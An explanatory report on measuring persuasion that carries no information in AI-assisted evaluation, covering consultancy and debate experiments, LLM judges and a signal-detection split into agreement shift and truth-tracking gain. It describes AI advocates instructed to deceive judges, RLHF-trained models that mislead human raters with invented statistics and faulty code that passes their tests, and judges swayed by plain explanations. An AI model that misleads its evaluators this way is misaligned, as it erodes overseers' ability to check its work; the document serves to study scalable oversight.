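# Measuring persuasion that carries no information in AI-assisted evaluation

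## What it means for persuasion to carry no information

AI-assisted evaluation means deciding whether an answer is right with the help of an AI system that explains the answer or argues for it. This help often changes the decision, sometimes because the argument brings out a reason that a wrong answer would not have had, and sometimes because it just makes people, or other AI systems, more willing to agree with whatever it supports. Researchers need to know how much each effect contributes, but they can't tell from the usual summary figures.

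In an invented example, a judge looks at 200 proposed answers, 100 of them true and 100 false. Alone, the judge accepts 60 of the true answers and 40 of the false ones. Then an advocate argues for every answer, true or false, and the judge accepts 75 of the true answers and 55 of the false ones. Acceptance has risen by 15 points in each group, so by any ordinary standard the advocate is persuasive. But the judge is no more accurate than before. Without the advocate, the judge was right 120 times, accepting 60 true answers and rejecting 60 false ones. With the advocate, the judge is still right 120 times, accepting 75 true answers and rejecting 45 false ones.

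The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right. The advocate is the person or model instructed to argue to the judge for one answer, called the assigned answer, which may be true or false. The no-advocate baseline is how the judge, or a comparable judge, answers the same questions without hearing any argument. In the example, the baseline is 60 and 40.

An effect of persuasion is uninformative when it would be the same size whichever answer were true. Someone who saw only how far the advocate had moved the judge would then learn nothing about which answer was right. The definition concerns the effect on the judge rather than the content of the message, so a message full of facts can still have an uninformative effect if an equally factual case for the opposite answer would have moved the judge just as far. The definition also covers negative effects, where an argument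 makes a judge more suspicious of everything. Experimenters cannot change which answer is true and have the same judge consider the question afresh, so they average over many questions. In consultancy, for example, a single advocate argues for the correct answer half the time. Most real effects are mixtures, in which arguments move the judge towards both true and false answers, but further towards true ones.

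### What the definition does and does not cover

An effect of equal size on true and false answers is easy to confuse with a misleading effect, which is larger on false answers. Suppose the advocate in the example had raised acceptance of true answers by 5 points and of false answers by 25. The average rise would still be 15 points, but the judge would be right only 100 times out of 200. A misleading effect does carry information, because a large shift toward accepting an answer is evidence against that answer.

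In real data, an explanation can raise acceptance of wrong and right answers by nearly the same amount. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to check answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation. With a plain explanation attached, the models' average acceptance of wrong answers rose from 57.6% to 70.3%, and of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%. These rises of 12.7 and 10.7 points are close to the pattern expected from an explanation that carries no information.

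Selecting true evidence in order to mislead is defined by how an advocate works, not by how large the effect is. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human advocates argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The advocates could reveal short passages, which the software marked as verbatim, so every quotation was genuine. In sessions with one advocate, those who argued for the wrong answer still deceived the judges 40% of the time. The researchers attributed 52% of the mistaken judgments in these sessions to the judge failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest advocate, though this is a rough figure because there were only about 25 mistakes. Checking each quotation for accuracy would have caught little of the problem. Whether such selection gives an equal effect or a misleading one depends on how good a case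 the material allows for each side.

Emotional or ornate style is a poor guide to whether persuasion carries information, though people tend to look for it first. A writer can make a heartfelt appeal while presenting excellent evidence, or support a falsehood in dry prose. Michael and colleagues traced just 8% of the same mistakes, about two cases, to rhetoric and style. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, from flattery to threats, and had three models rate how much rhetoric each technique produced. The ratings did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. On average, the persuasive versions did no better than the plain explanation.

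Style may have more effect on people. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that quiz takers agreed more often with persuaders who used words of total certainty such as "completely". This exploratory analysis of word counts measured overall agreement, so it does not show whether confident wording works equally well for true and false answers.

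### Three places where it matters

The first place is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this will teach the model to sound truthful without being truthful. Even a perfectly equal effect causes trouble. In the invented example, a model that learned to argue like the advocate would gain 15 points of approval without becoming more accurate.

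*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF by giving people a few minutes per item to judge whether the outputs were correct. On programming problems, training raised human approval by 14.3 points while correctness hardly changed. The raters' error rate rose 14.4 points, from 31.3% to 45.7%, so nearly every added approval was a mistake, which makes this a severe case of the misleading pattern. The trained model's faulty programs tended to pass the few tests that raters wrote. On reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics or cherry-picked passages. However, the trained model also gave different answers from the untrained one, so the comparison does not isolate persuasion as it would if the answer stayed fixed and only the argument changed.

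People who check an answer with an AI's help are in a similar position, though here the AI is often right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were fairly priced. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, and some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Compared with the verdict alone, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4% and of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%. The rise for wrong advice is less certain, because only a quarter of the trials included wrong advice and a test across all four versions of the display did not detect a difference in how often people accepted it.

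In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found evidence that explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong AI predictions. The same conversations can also look uninformative by one measure and quite informative by another. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise average belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Yet when participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations that argued against a conspiracy had a large positive effect on the posts, while those that argued for it had little effect.

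LLM judges, large language models that grade or check answers, are the remaining case. They now do much of the grading in training and testing, and they commonly read an answer together with its explanation. In Cai and colleagues' main set, 84 of the 180 answers were correct, or 47%. At the judges' average acceptance rates for that mix, a tester who trusted them would have put the score at about 67% from the bare answers and about 78% from the same answers with plain explanations.

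### Why one overall figure cannot separate the parts

In the quiz experiment of Liu and colleagues, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with quiz takers and tried to steer them to one of two options, sometimes the correct one and sometimes not. Overall, people chose the option it argued for 67.5% of the time, an average of 88.6% when that option was correct and 45.7% when it was wrong. Even the gap between those two rates is hard to interpret without a baseline, because people who took the quiz alone were already right 70.2% of the time and would have picked most of the correct options anyway.

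Measured against those solo quiz takers, accuracy rose by 12.2 points when the model argued for the truth and fell by 15.1 points when it argued against it. Average the two conditions and accuracy comes to about 69%, against 70% for people working alone. A reader who saw only that comparison could easily conclude that the model had no effect. (The paper gives 82.4% accuracy in the truthful condition, which is hard to square with 88.6% compliance on two-option questions, so the exact sizes deserve some caution.)

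Overall accuracy also depends on how often the advocate is right. In the used-car experiment, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the AI was correct on 75% of the cars by design, so agreeing with it more often was bound to help even if people's judgment didn't improve. If the AI had been right half the time and people had accepted correct and wrong advice at the same rates, accuracy would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. Mishra and colleagues also conclude that a team's accuracy can improve because people agree with the AI more or because they get better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice, and that the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish the two.

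Using an even mix of true and false answers prevents a general rise in agreement from looking like an improvement, but accuracy then doesn't show the rise at all. Cai and colleagues note that on a balanced set, a judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. In their data, accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average, while the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points, depending on the type of explanation.

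### Signal detection theory in words

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these things. In this model, each answer seems plausible to the judge to some degree. True answers tend to seem more plausible than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge sets a threshold and accepts every answer above it. Accepting a true answer is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm.

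Two quantities then describe the judge. Discriminability, written d', is how far apart the true and false answers lie on the plausibility scale, relative to the spread within each group. It does not depend on the threshold. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a judge with a lower criterion accepts answers more readily. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms, as in the invented example. An argument that helps the judge tell true answers from false ones moves the two groups apart, so hits can rise without an increase in false alarms.

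An argument could lower the judge's threshold for accepting answers, or it could make every answer, true or false, seem a little more plausible. Both would produce exactly the same pattern of acceptances, so "the criterion moved" describes that pattern and not what happened in the judge's mind.

In these terms, the plain explanations in the experiment by Cai and colleagues clearly moved the average criterion towards acceptance. The estimated average change in discriminability was close to zero, but it is uncertain enough that a modest change in either direction is possible.

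The threshold can move in the other direction too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Each recommendation came with either no account of how the assistant had checked it or an account of varying detail. The auditors rejected 39% of the sound recommendations when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. They still caught almost every flawed recommendation, so the detailed accounts did not lull them, as had been feared. (These figures come from the version in which the evidence did not name the restaurant it described; naming it reduced the problem but did not remove it.) Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 while discriminability held up. The auditors had become more willing to reject, and because they already caught nearly all the errors,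 the additional rejections fell mostly on sound recommendations. Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as a hit, so a lower criterion in their tables means a greater willingness to reject, the reverse of the usage here.

Measuring only how often a judge accepts wrong claims can make a remedy look far better than it is. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users dispute the answers of seven language models, applying the same kinds of pressure whether the users were right or wrong. Here the user is the advocate and the model is the judge. When wrong users claimed authority, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave way 97% of the time. An instruction to change an answer only for reasons that survived a re-check reduced this to 11%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted correction from users who were right, from 99% to 38%. Some of the change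 was a real gain in discriminability, though Basta and colleagues warn that part of the measured gain comes from starting with a model that agreed to nearly everything. For another model, GPT-6 Luna, the instruction reduced concessions to right and wrong users alike, and discriminability did not improve.

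## Setting up the experiment: an advocate who argues both sides

To measure how much of an effect depends on the truth, experimenters need advocates who argue for true and false answers under the same conditions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy, which randomly assigns a lone advocate, the consultant, to defend either the correct answer or a wrong one to a judge who knows less. They meant it as a comparison for debate, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before one judge, and as a worst case of training on human approval. In ordinary training, a model may well be right more than half the time and any deception is a by-product, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong answer is instructed to deceive.

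### The original consultancies

The questions about science-fiction stories came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. Each judge saw the question and two possible answers, but not the story, and wrote down how likely each answer seemed. The consultant then argued in rounds of up to 1,500 characters, which could include up to 500 characters of certified quotation. After each round, the judge revised the probabilities and either asked for another round or ended the session.

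Nineteen people served as both advocates and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In some sessions the language model GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, but the judge was always a person. There were 413 sessions in all.

| Type of session | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% |
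| AI debate | 87 | 78% |

The gap between human consultancy and human debate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither AI figure differs reliably from the human ones. Comparisons between rows also need some caution because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and AI advocates in July, by which time the participants had changed. This doesn't affect comparisons between true and false assignments within consultancy, because those were random.

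Because the sides were evenly split, the 74% shows that judges could tell true assignments from false ones fairly well, but it doesn't show how much more willing they had become to agree.

Michael and colleagues read the human sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer and tagged each with one or more causes. In debates, the most common cause was that the advocate for the correct answer left out important evidence (46% of mistakes). In consultancies, it was a failure to extract key evidence (52%). The consultant exploited a judge's false hunch in 24% of the consultancy mistakes, and the judge missed a clear argument from an honest consultant in 20%.

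Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger version with AI advocates and 21 human judges, and found the same failure to extract evidence in 74% of consultancy mistakes. In 14%, the judge had agreed with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. They explain that the failure to extract evidence is hard to avoid because, when a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell an honest consultant who has none from a dishonest one who is hiding it, and so has the same grounds for accepting a false answer as a true one.

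Error analysis can't measure uninformative persuasion, however, because it covers only wrong decisions. It misses cases where a judge accepts a true answer merely because the consultant seemed sure of it.

### Questions with a known answer

The experimenter has to know the right answer. If the answer key is wrong, a sound argument for the truth counts as persuasion towards a falsehood, which makes persuasion look less informative than it is. Michael and colleagues asked advocates, who had read the story, to rate the official answer after each debate. The advocates rated it evenly disputable 10% of the time and more wrong than right 3% of the time, which suggests that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and found unambiguous, and that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds answered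 correctly.

About a third of the questions in Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment were forecasts. For these, the AI persuader received only the recent trend and was told to treat the outcome it thought more likely as correct. If it guessed wrong, it argued for the false answer when assigned the true one, and vice versa. This may partly explain why the study's compliance and accuracy figures are inconsistent with each other.

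The false answer should be plausible. An advocate assigned a silly answer will fail, which makes persuasion look more truth-sensitive than it would be in a close case. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both used the wrong option that earlier readers had marked as the most tempting. Kenton, Siegel et al. (2024) generally picked a wrong option at random in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

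The difficulty of the questions also limits what the experiment can detect. Liu and colleagues point out that because people working alone already got about 70% right, truthful persuasion had less room to raise accuracy than deceptive persuasion had to lower it. They recommend questions that people answer correctly closer to half the time.

### What gives the advocate an advantage

A judge who can answer the question just as well alone has little reason to listen to the advocate. Experimenters have given the advocate an advantage in several ways, and the method they choose affects how much information an argument could carry.

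When the judge cannot read the text, an advocate's argument can provide a lot of information. The judge starts with almost nothing, so one well-chosen passage may settle the question, but only if the judge can trust it. Khan and colleagues compared three versions of their experiment with AI judges, in which advocates could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Without certified quotations, an advocate for the wrong answer can invent a different story, and the judge has no way to find out. Even with certified quotations, advocates can be very selective about what they show. The human consultants in the original experiment revealed only 5.8% of the story on average.

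When the advocate's only advantage is greater ability, it sees the same material as the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this setup by having a strong model argue to weaker ones about questions in mathematics, logic and science. Such an argument can supply a fact the judge never learned or a step it overlooked, but the argument carries information only as far as the judge can tell good steps from bad ones. The judge can also ignore the advocate and rely on what it already knows. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 argue both sides to Claude 2, a weaker model, Claude 2 did no better than it had alone. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit.

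A third possibility is to give the advocate tools that the judge lacks. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some advocates, but not the judge, a calculator for school mathematics problems. The advocate can then report a result that the judge would struggle to compute. But the judge can't tell whether a total is right just by looking at it, so the information lies mostly in the steps the judge can check by hand.

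An advocate can look uninformative because the task gave the judge nothing to check. The same advocate might look quite different with certified quotations, so any report of the result should state what the judge could verify.

### Random sides, or both sides of every question

Michael and colleagues chose at random which answer the consultant argued for. Alternatively, the same advocate can argue for each answer to every question, before different judges. Kenton and colleagues did this by running two consultancies per question, and Khan and colleagues did the same with AI judges.

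Some answers are easier to defend than others, and with a few dozen questions, chance could easily give the true side more than its share of the easy ones. Having the advocate argue both sides of every question cancels out that difference and shows the experimenter which questions allow a good case for the false answer. This design requires twice as many arguments, and it requires more judges because a person who has heard the case for one answer can't judge the case for the other without having been exposed to the first. AI judges avoid this problem, since the experimenter can start each one with no memory of the other session.

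Khan and colleagues randomised each assignment separately for their human judges, rather than giving every judge twelve true assignments and twelve false ones. If the split is always even, a judge who has agreed with the first several consultants has reason to expect that the rest will be lying. Because separate randomisation gives some judges an uneven mix, they calculated accuracy separately for true and false assignments and then averaged the two. Suppose a judge who accepts everything happens to get 14 true assignments out of 24. Raw accuracy would be 58%, but averaging 100% and 0% gives the correct score of 50%.

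An experimenter with enough judges can have both advantages by preparing both versions of every question and randomly choosing which version each judge sees. The experimenter should also randomise the order of the answers, because AI judges often favour the answer in one position. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to AI judges twice, with the answers' positions swapped, but Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order was enough.

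### A baseline without the advocate

In the original consultancies, each judge's baseline was the probabilities they wrote down at the start. This takes little extra work and removes differences between judges from the comparison. But answering first may affect the later answer. Some judges will defend an answer they have already given, and others may change it just because they are asked again.

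Liu and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning a fifth of their quiz takers to work alone. Using a separate group requires more people, because differences between individuals no longer cancel out. The group also needs to answer the same questions as the other group. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges got 60% right without a transcript. But nobody could judge the same story twice, so these judgments used 24 questions that were not in the main test. The rise from 60% to the accuracy with an advocate therefore reflects both the effect of the arguments and any difference between the two sets of questions.

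That 60% is also surprising because judges in the earlier experiment began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Both experiments used questions from the same source, filtered in similar ways. The difference may arise because people who report 50% still have a slight hunch, which affects their answer when they have to choose. Whatever the cause, the baseline should collect responses in the same form as the main experiment.

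On questions with two options, one baseline group can serve for both of the advocate's assignments. If people working alone choose the correct answer 60% of the time, the baseline is 60% when the advocate argues for the true answer and 40% when it argues for the false one. AI judges make this simpler, since the same model can answer with the argument in one session and without it in another.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge with no advocate is a weak baseline when there is a hidden text, because the judge has less information as well as no argument. This is a serious problem for showing that an oversight method works well, since almost any help would beat that baseline. It matters less for measuring persuasion, where the aim is to learn what changed when the advocate spoke. But the comparison can't show whether the quotations or the arguments around them caused the change.

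### A fixed message or a conversation

An experimenter can send one fixed message to many judges, so differences in their decisions can't come from differences in what they read. The experimenter can also edit the message and test it again. In a conversation, each judge hears something different, partly because they ask different questions. But conversation is closer to how people use AI systems, and it lets a suspicious judge press for evidence.

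Studies disagree on how much this matters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that being on the true side helped an AI advocate less in a conversation than with a single fixed argument, and they suggest that the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. Their experiment used only 100 questions and one small judge model. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, while Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues also found no significant difference between human judges who held the conversation themselves and those who read a transcript in which an AI had asked the questions. Such a transcript is a useful compromise because it contains some questioning but can stay the same for every reader.

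If judges do converse, the experimenter has to decide who ends the session. Michael and colleagues left it to the judges, and in 8% of the consultancy mistakes the judge had stopped after a single round. Partly for this reason, Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three. They also limited the length of arguments, because AI judges tended to prefer longer arguments even when those were worse. Without such a limit, an advocate who writes more on one side could produce a difference that is unrelated to the evidence.

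### Paying judges and telling them about the advocate

A judge with nothing at stake may agree out of politeness or to finish sooner, and either would raise acceptance of true and false answers alike. Liu and colleagues therefore paid quiz takers for correct answers, and paid the human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. They admit that people in ordinary life seldom get immediate cash for being right, so the results may apply less well there.

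Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and used a leaderboard instead, ranking judges by their average score. The score for a session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. A judge at 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong.

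Under this rule, judges score best on average when they report their actual confidence. A judge who is 80% sure averages −0.72 by reporting 80%, but −1.34 by reporting 99%, because the rare large losses outweigh the small gains. The penalty for extra rounds is low enough that a judge who is 90% sure benefits from continuing even if another round would add only about two percentage points of confidence.

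Such scoring rules work only if people understand them. Khan and colleagues tried a different one, based on squared errors, which also rewards honest probabilities, but many judges concluded that they should always claim maximum confidence. The researchers then removed the score from the screen, asked for honest probabilities and had everyone practise with a calibration game.

Judges' beliefs about the advocate matter as much as their pay. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Participants then have to guess how often the advocate is right, and those used to helpful chatbots may guess high. If judges know that the advocate defends the true answer exactly half the time, its support for an answer is not evidence by itself, and any general rise in agreement is harder to explain as reasonable trust.

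Judges also learn as they go. When Claude was the persuader in that experiment, agreement with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each successive question, while agreement with correct answers showed no clear decline. After quiz takers had seen Claude argue against an answer they were confident was right, their overall agreement was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Persuasion will therefore tend to look more informative in a long session than in a short one, so experimenters should randomise the order of the questions and record each one's position. Telling judges whether they were right speeds up this learning. Michael and colleagues gave judges this feedback after every session because they wanted them to be as good as possible, whereas Khan and colleagues stopped giving it after training.

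### When the advocate argues the false side badly

All of this assumes the advocate tries equally hard on both sides, but AI advocates often don't. Developers train most public models to be honest, and a model defending a false answer may refuse, argue weakly or admit halfway through that the other answer is right. The judge then rejects the false answer for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the arguments.

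Even a modest number of such concessions can distort the measurement. In the invented example of the 200 answers, the advocate brought acceptance to 75% for true answers and 55% for false ones without improving accuracy. If the advocate concedes in a fifth of the false assignments and the judge always rejects those, acceptance of false answers drops from 55% to 44%, and accuracy rises from 60% to 65.5%. The advocate now seems to help the judge find the truth, but the improvement comes entirely from its concessions.

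Something like this happened with GPT-4 in the original consultancies, where judges recognized dishonest AI consultants more often than they believed honest ones. Although GPT-4 had instructions not to concede, judges found that asking it about the other answer, or for a summary of the whole story, often led it to reveal that it was lying. The 80% accuracy in AI consultancy is therefore partly due to GPT-4 lying poorly.

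Khan and colleagues ran into the problem repeatedly and describe several remedies. They gave the advocate the same instructions on both sides, changing only the assigned answer. When they gave false-side advocates special advice on deception, judges became more accurate, usually because the advocates admitted what they were doing. Advocates conceded less often when they restated their assigned answer before arguing, and when the questions had a tempting wrong option. Liu and colleagues instead told the model outright when to argue for the wrong answer, presenting the task as a game in which the other player had agreed to let it lie.

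Khan and colleagues also warn against choosing instructions by how accurate they make the judge, since an advocate that always gives up on the false side would make the judge perfectly accurate. They chose the instructions that led the advocate to win most often when it argued both sides. Even a small change in wording could make the advocate concede more often, and one revision did so on an additional 3% of questions. Wording that helped one company's model sometimes failed with another's, so the check has to use the model that will do the arguing. If no wording works, Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to be honest.

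Before the main run, someone who doesn't know the answers should read a sample of arguments from each side and act as the judge. Counting refusals, concessions and quotations separately for true and false assignments will reveal most of the clues that give away the side. Writing time can be a less obvious clue. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer, so the researchers held back each speech until both were ready.

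The advocate will probably still concede in some sessions, and dropping only those sessions creates a new bias. The false answers left in the data would be the easiest ones to defend, while the true answers would still cover every question. If the advocate has argued both sides, the experimenter can instead drop the whole question and report the results with and without it.

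## Splitting the effect using counts of right and wrong acceptances

An experiment with an advocate on both sides and a baseline with no advocate produces four numbers. H is the share of true assigned answers that the judge accepts after hearing the advocate, and F is the share of false ones. H₀ and F₀ are the same shares without an advocate. In the invented example of the 200 answers, H₀ is 60%, F₀ is 40%, H is 75% and F is 55%.

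### Three quantities from four rates

The advocate raises acceptance of true answers by H − H₀ and acceptance of false answers by F − F₀. If the effect had nothing to do with the truth, the two rises would be equal. Their average therefore measures how far the judge moved towards the advocate whichever answer was true, and half the difference between them measures how much the movement depended on the truth:

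S = [(H − H₀) + (F − F₀)] / 2

D = [(H − H₀) − (F − F₀)] / 2

S is the agreement shift and D is the truth-tracking gain. The split loses nothing, because S + D gives back the rise for true answers and S − D gives back the rise for false ones. A third quantity, the uninformative share, compares their sizes:

U = |S| / (|S| + |D|)

U ranges from 0, when the average rise is zero but the two rises differ, to 1, when the two rises are equal. It is undefined when S and D are both zero and very unstable when both are small, so it is hard to interpret without S and D. All three names are proposed here, but the quantities come from standard signal detection theory.

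D has a simple meaning when half the assigned answers are true. The judge is right after accepting a true answer or rejecting a false one, so accuracy is

½H + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(H − F).

Subtracting the same expression for the baseline gives ½[(H − F) − (H₀ − F₀)], which rearranges to D, so D is the change in accuracy.

So a consultancy experiment that reports only accuracy with and without the consultant gives D but not S. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with a consultant who argued for a randomly chosen side. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, so D was −1.4 points. The consultant also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. That would fit a sizeable agreement shift, but its size can't be calculated from the two accuracies.

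With an uneven mix of true and false answers, S affects accuracy too, which is why accuracy rose in the used-car experiment even though D was only 0.6 points, against an S of 9.0. (How often an advocate has to be right before listening pays is a separate question.)

On questions with two options, S can be calculated without a baseline. Someone who picks the right option 70% of the time when working alone picks the wrong one 30% of the time, so H₀ and F₀ always add to 100%, and S is the average of H and F minus 50 points. If people choose the advocate's option 60% of the time when the advocate argues for the right option on half the questions, the agreement shift S is 10 points. D still depends on how well people do alone.

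### When the truth-tracking gain is negative

Suppose three advocates all argue to a judge who starts at 60% accuracy, as in the invented example.

| Rise for true answers | Rise for false answers | S | D | U | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | +10 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | −10 | 0.6 | 50% |

U ignores signs, so it is 0.6 for both of the last two advocates, even though one helps the judge and the other reduces the judge to guessing. A report of U therefore needs to include the sign of D. For the last advocate, a fair summary would be that 60% of the effect was uninformative and the rest was misleading.

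It would also be wrong to count a negative D as additional uninformative persuasion and set U to 1, because a misleading effect carries information. The distinction also matters in practice, because a judge who has only become too ready to agree could correct this by demanding more before accepting an answer, but being stricter will not restore a lost ability to tell true answers from false ones.

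### The same split on the signal detection scale

An increase in the acceptance rate from 50% to 54% is the same number of percentage points as an increase from 95% to 99%, but the second removes most of the remaining rejections. Signal detection theory has a scale that accounts for this difference.

In its usual form, the theory assumes that the plausibility of true answers follows a bell curve and that the plausibility of false answers follows another of the same width. Take the standard deviation of the curves as the unit and put zero halfway between their centres. The true answers then centre on +d'/2 and the false ones on −d'/2, and the judge accepts everything above the threshold c. The function z converts a share into a distance in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The share of each curve above the threshold follows from the distance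 between its centre and c:

z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives discriminability, and adding them gives the criterion:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Cai and colleagues used an equivalent pair of formulas for their AI judges. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to AI models that refuse requests. In that paper, a hit means refusing an unsafe request, so a lower c means a model is readier to refuse rather than to accept.

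To split an effect on this scale, replace each of the four rates with its z value and calculate S and D as before. The average rise is then −Δc, where Δ means the change from the baseline, and half the difference between the rises is Δd'/2. The uninformative share becomes

U = |Δc| / (|Δc| + |Δd'|/2).

The change in d' has to be halved because d' is the whole distance between the two curves, whereas D is half a difference.

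In the invented example, c falls from 0 to −0.40 and d' rises from 0.51 to 0.55, so U is 0.95 on this scale, compared with exactly 1 in percentage points. The two scales usually give results about this close, though a small D can be positive on one and negative on the other.

For the plain explanations that Cai and colleagues tested, S was 11.7 points and D was −1.0, and U was about 0.9 on either scale. These averages hide large differences between judges, because the same explanations could help one judge and mislead another. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, S was 38 points and D was −1, so the effect was almost purely uninformative. InternVL3.5-8B had an S of 23 and a D of −9, so the explanations also misled it. GPT-5.6 Luna had an S of −2 and a D of +8, so the explanations helped it catch wrong answers and accept right ones. Each judge evaluated only 180 answers, so the individual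 figures are rough.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z value. The usual remedy is the loglinear correction, which adds half an acceptance to each count and one to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* also uses it. A judge who accepts 20 true answers out of 20 then has a rate of 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. When each judge has answered enough questions, it is better to calculate d' and c for each judge and average the results, because pooling strict judges with lenient ones makes the group look less discerning than its members are.

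### A quiz with incentives on both sides

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues provides everything this calculation needs. They ran it online on 10 February 2025 with 1,242 people in the United States, randomly divided into 354 persuaders and 888 quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version).

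Each quiz had ten two-option questions drawn from three sets of 18 questions. The trivia set consisted of true-or-false statements. The illusion set paired a real answer with an invented one, such as the Incas and the fictitious "Shiamesh" in a question about which lacked a written language. The forecasting set covered events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader should argue for the correct answer or the wrong one, so nearly every quiz taker encountered both kinds of persuasion.

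The partners took turns writing at least two messages each and had two to three minutes per question. Both human and AI persuaders knew the correct answers to the trivia and illusion questions. Claude's instructions also specified when to argue for a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also has an AI advisor argue for a given answer, but its instructions state that it is "not important whether the answer is correct". That wording gives a model less reason to treat the false side differently.

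Everyone in the quiz experiment earned £5. Bonuses of £10 went to the 50 most persuasive human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. Quiz takers who worked alone had a 14% chance of a bonus, compared with 7% for those with a partner. They could also move on after 20 seconds, while those with a partner had to stay for two minutes. Either difference could affect accuracy slightly without any persuasion, and D would include that effect.

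In a follow-up, 374 people took a quiz with DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and 185 took it alone. Liu and colleagues used no human persuaders this time, and they replaced the forecasts with six questions about finance and twelve about conspiracy theories, some of which were real conspiracies.

The study reports accuracy, which equals H when the persuader argues for the truth. When the persuader argues for the wrong answer, F is 100% minus accuracy. For example, when Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 55.1%, so F was 44.9%, compared with an F₀ of 29.8% for people working alone.

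| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, true side | Accuracy, false side | S | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 13.65 | −1.45 | 0.90 |
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 12.9 | −4.6 | 0.74 |

Claude's effect was almost entirely uninformative. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d') was 1.06 both before and after persuasion, while the criterion (c) fell from 0 to −0.40. These values come from group averages because ten questions per person are too few to estimate individual ones. Claude shifted agreement nearly 6 points more than the human persuaders did, but this extra persuasion did not improve accuracy.

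DeepSeek has the lowest U in the table but was the worst of the three for its listeners, because the rest of its effect misled them. Discriminability also fell, from 1.37 to 1.18, so the use of percentage points cannot be the only cause of the result, though the high baseline could still contribute.

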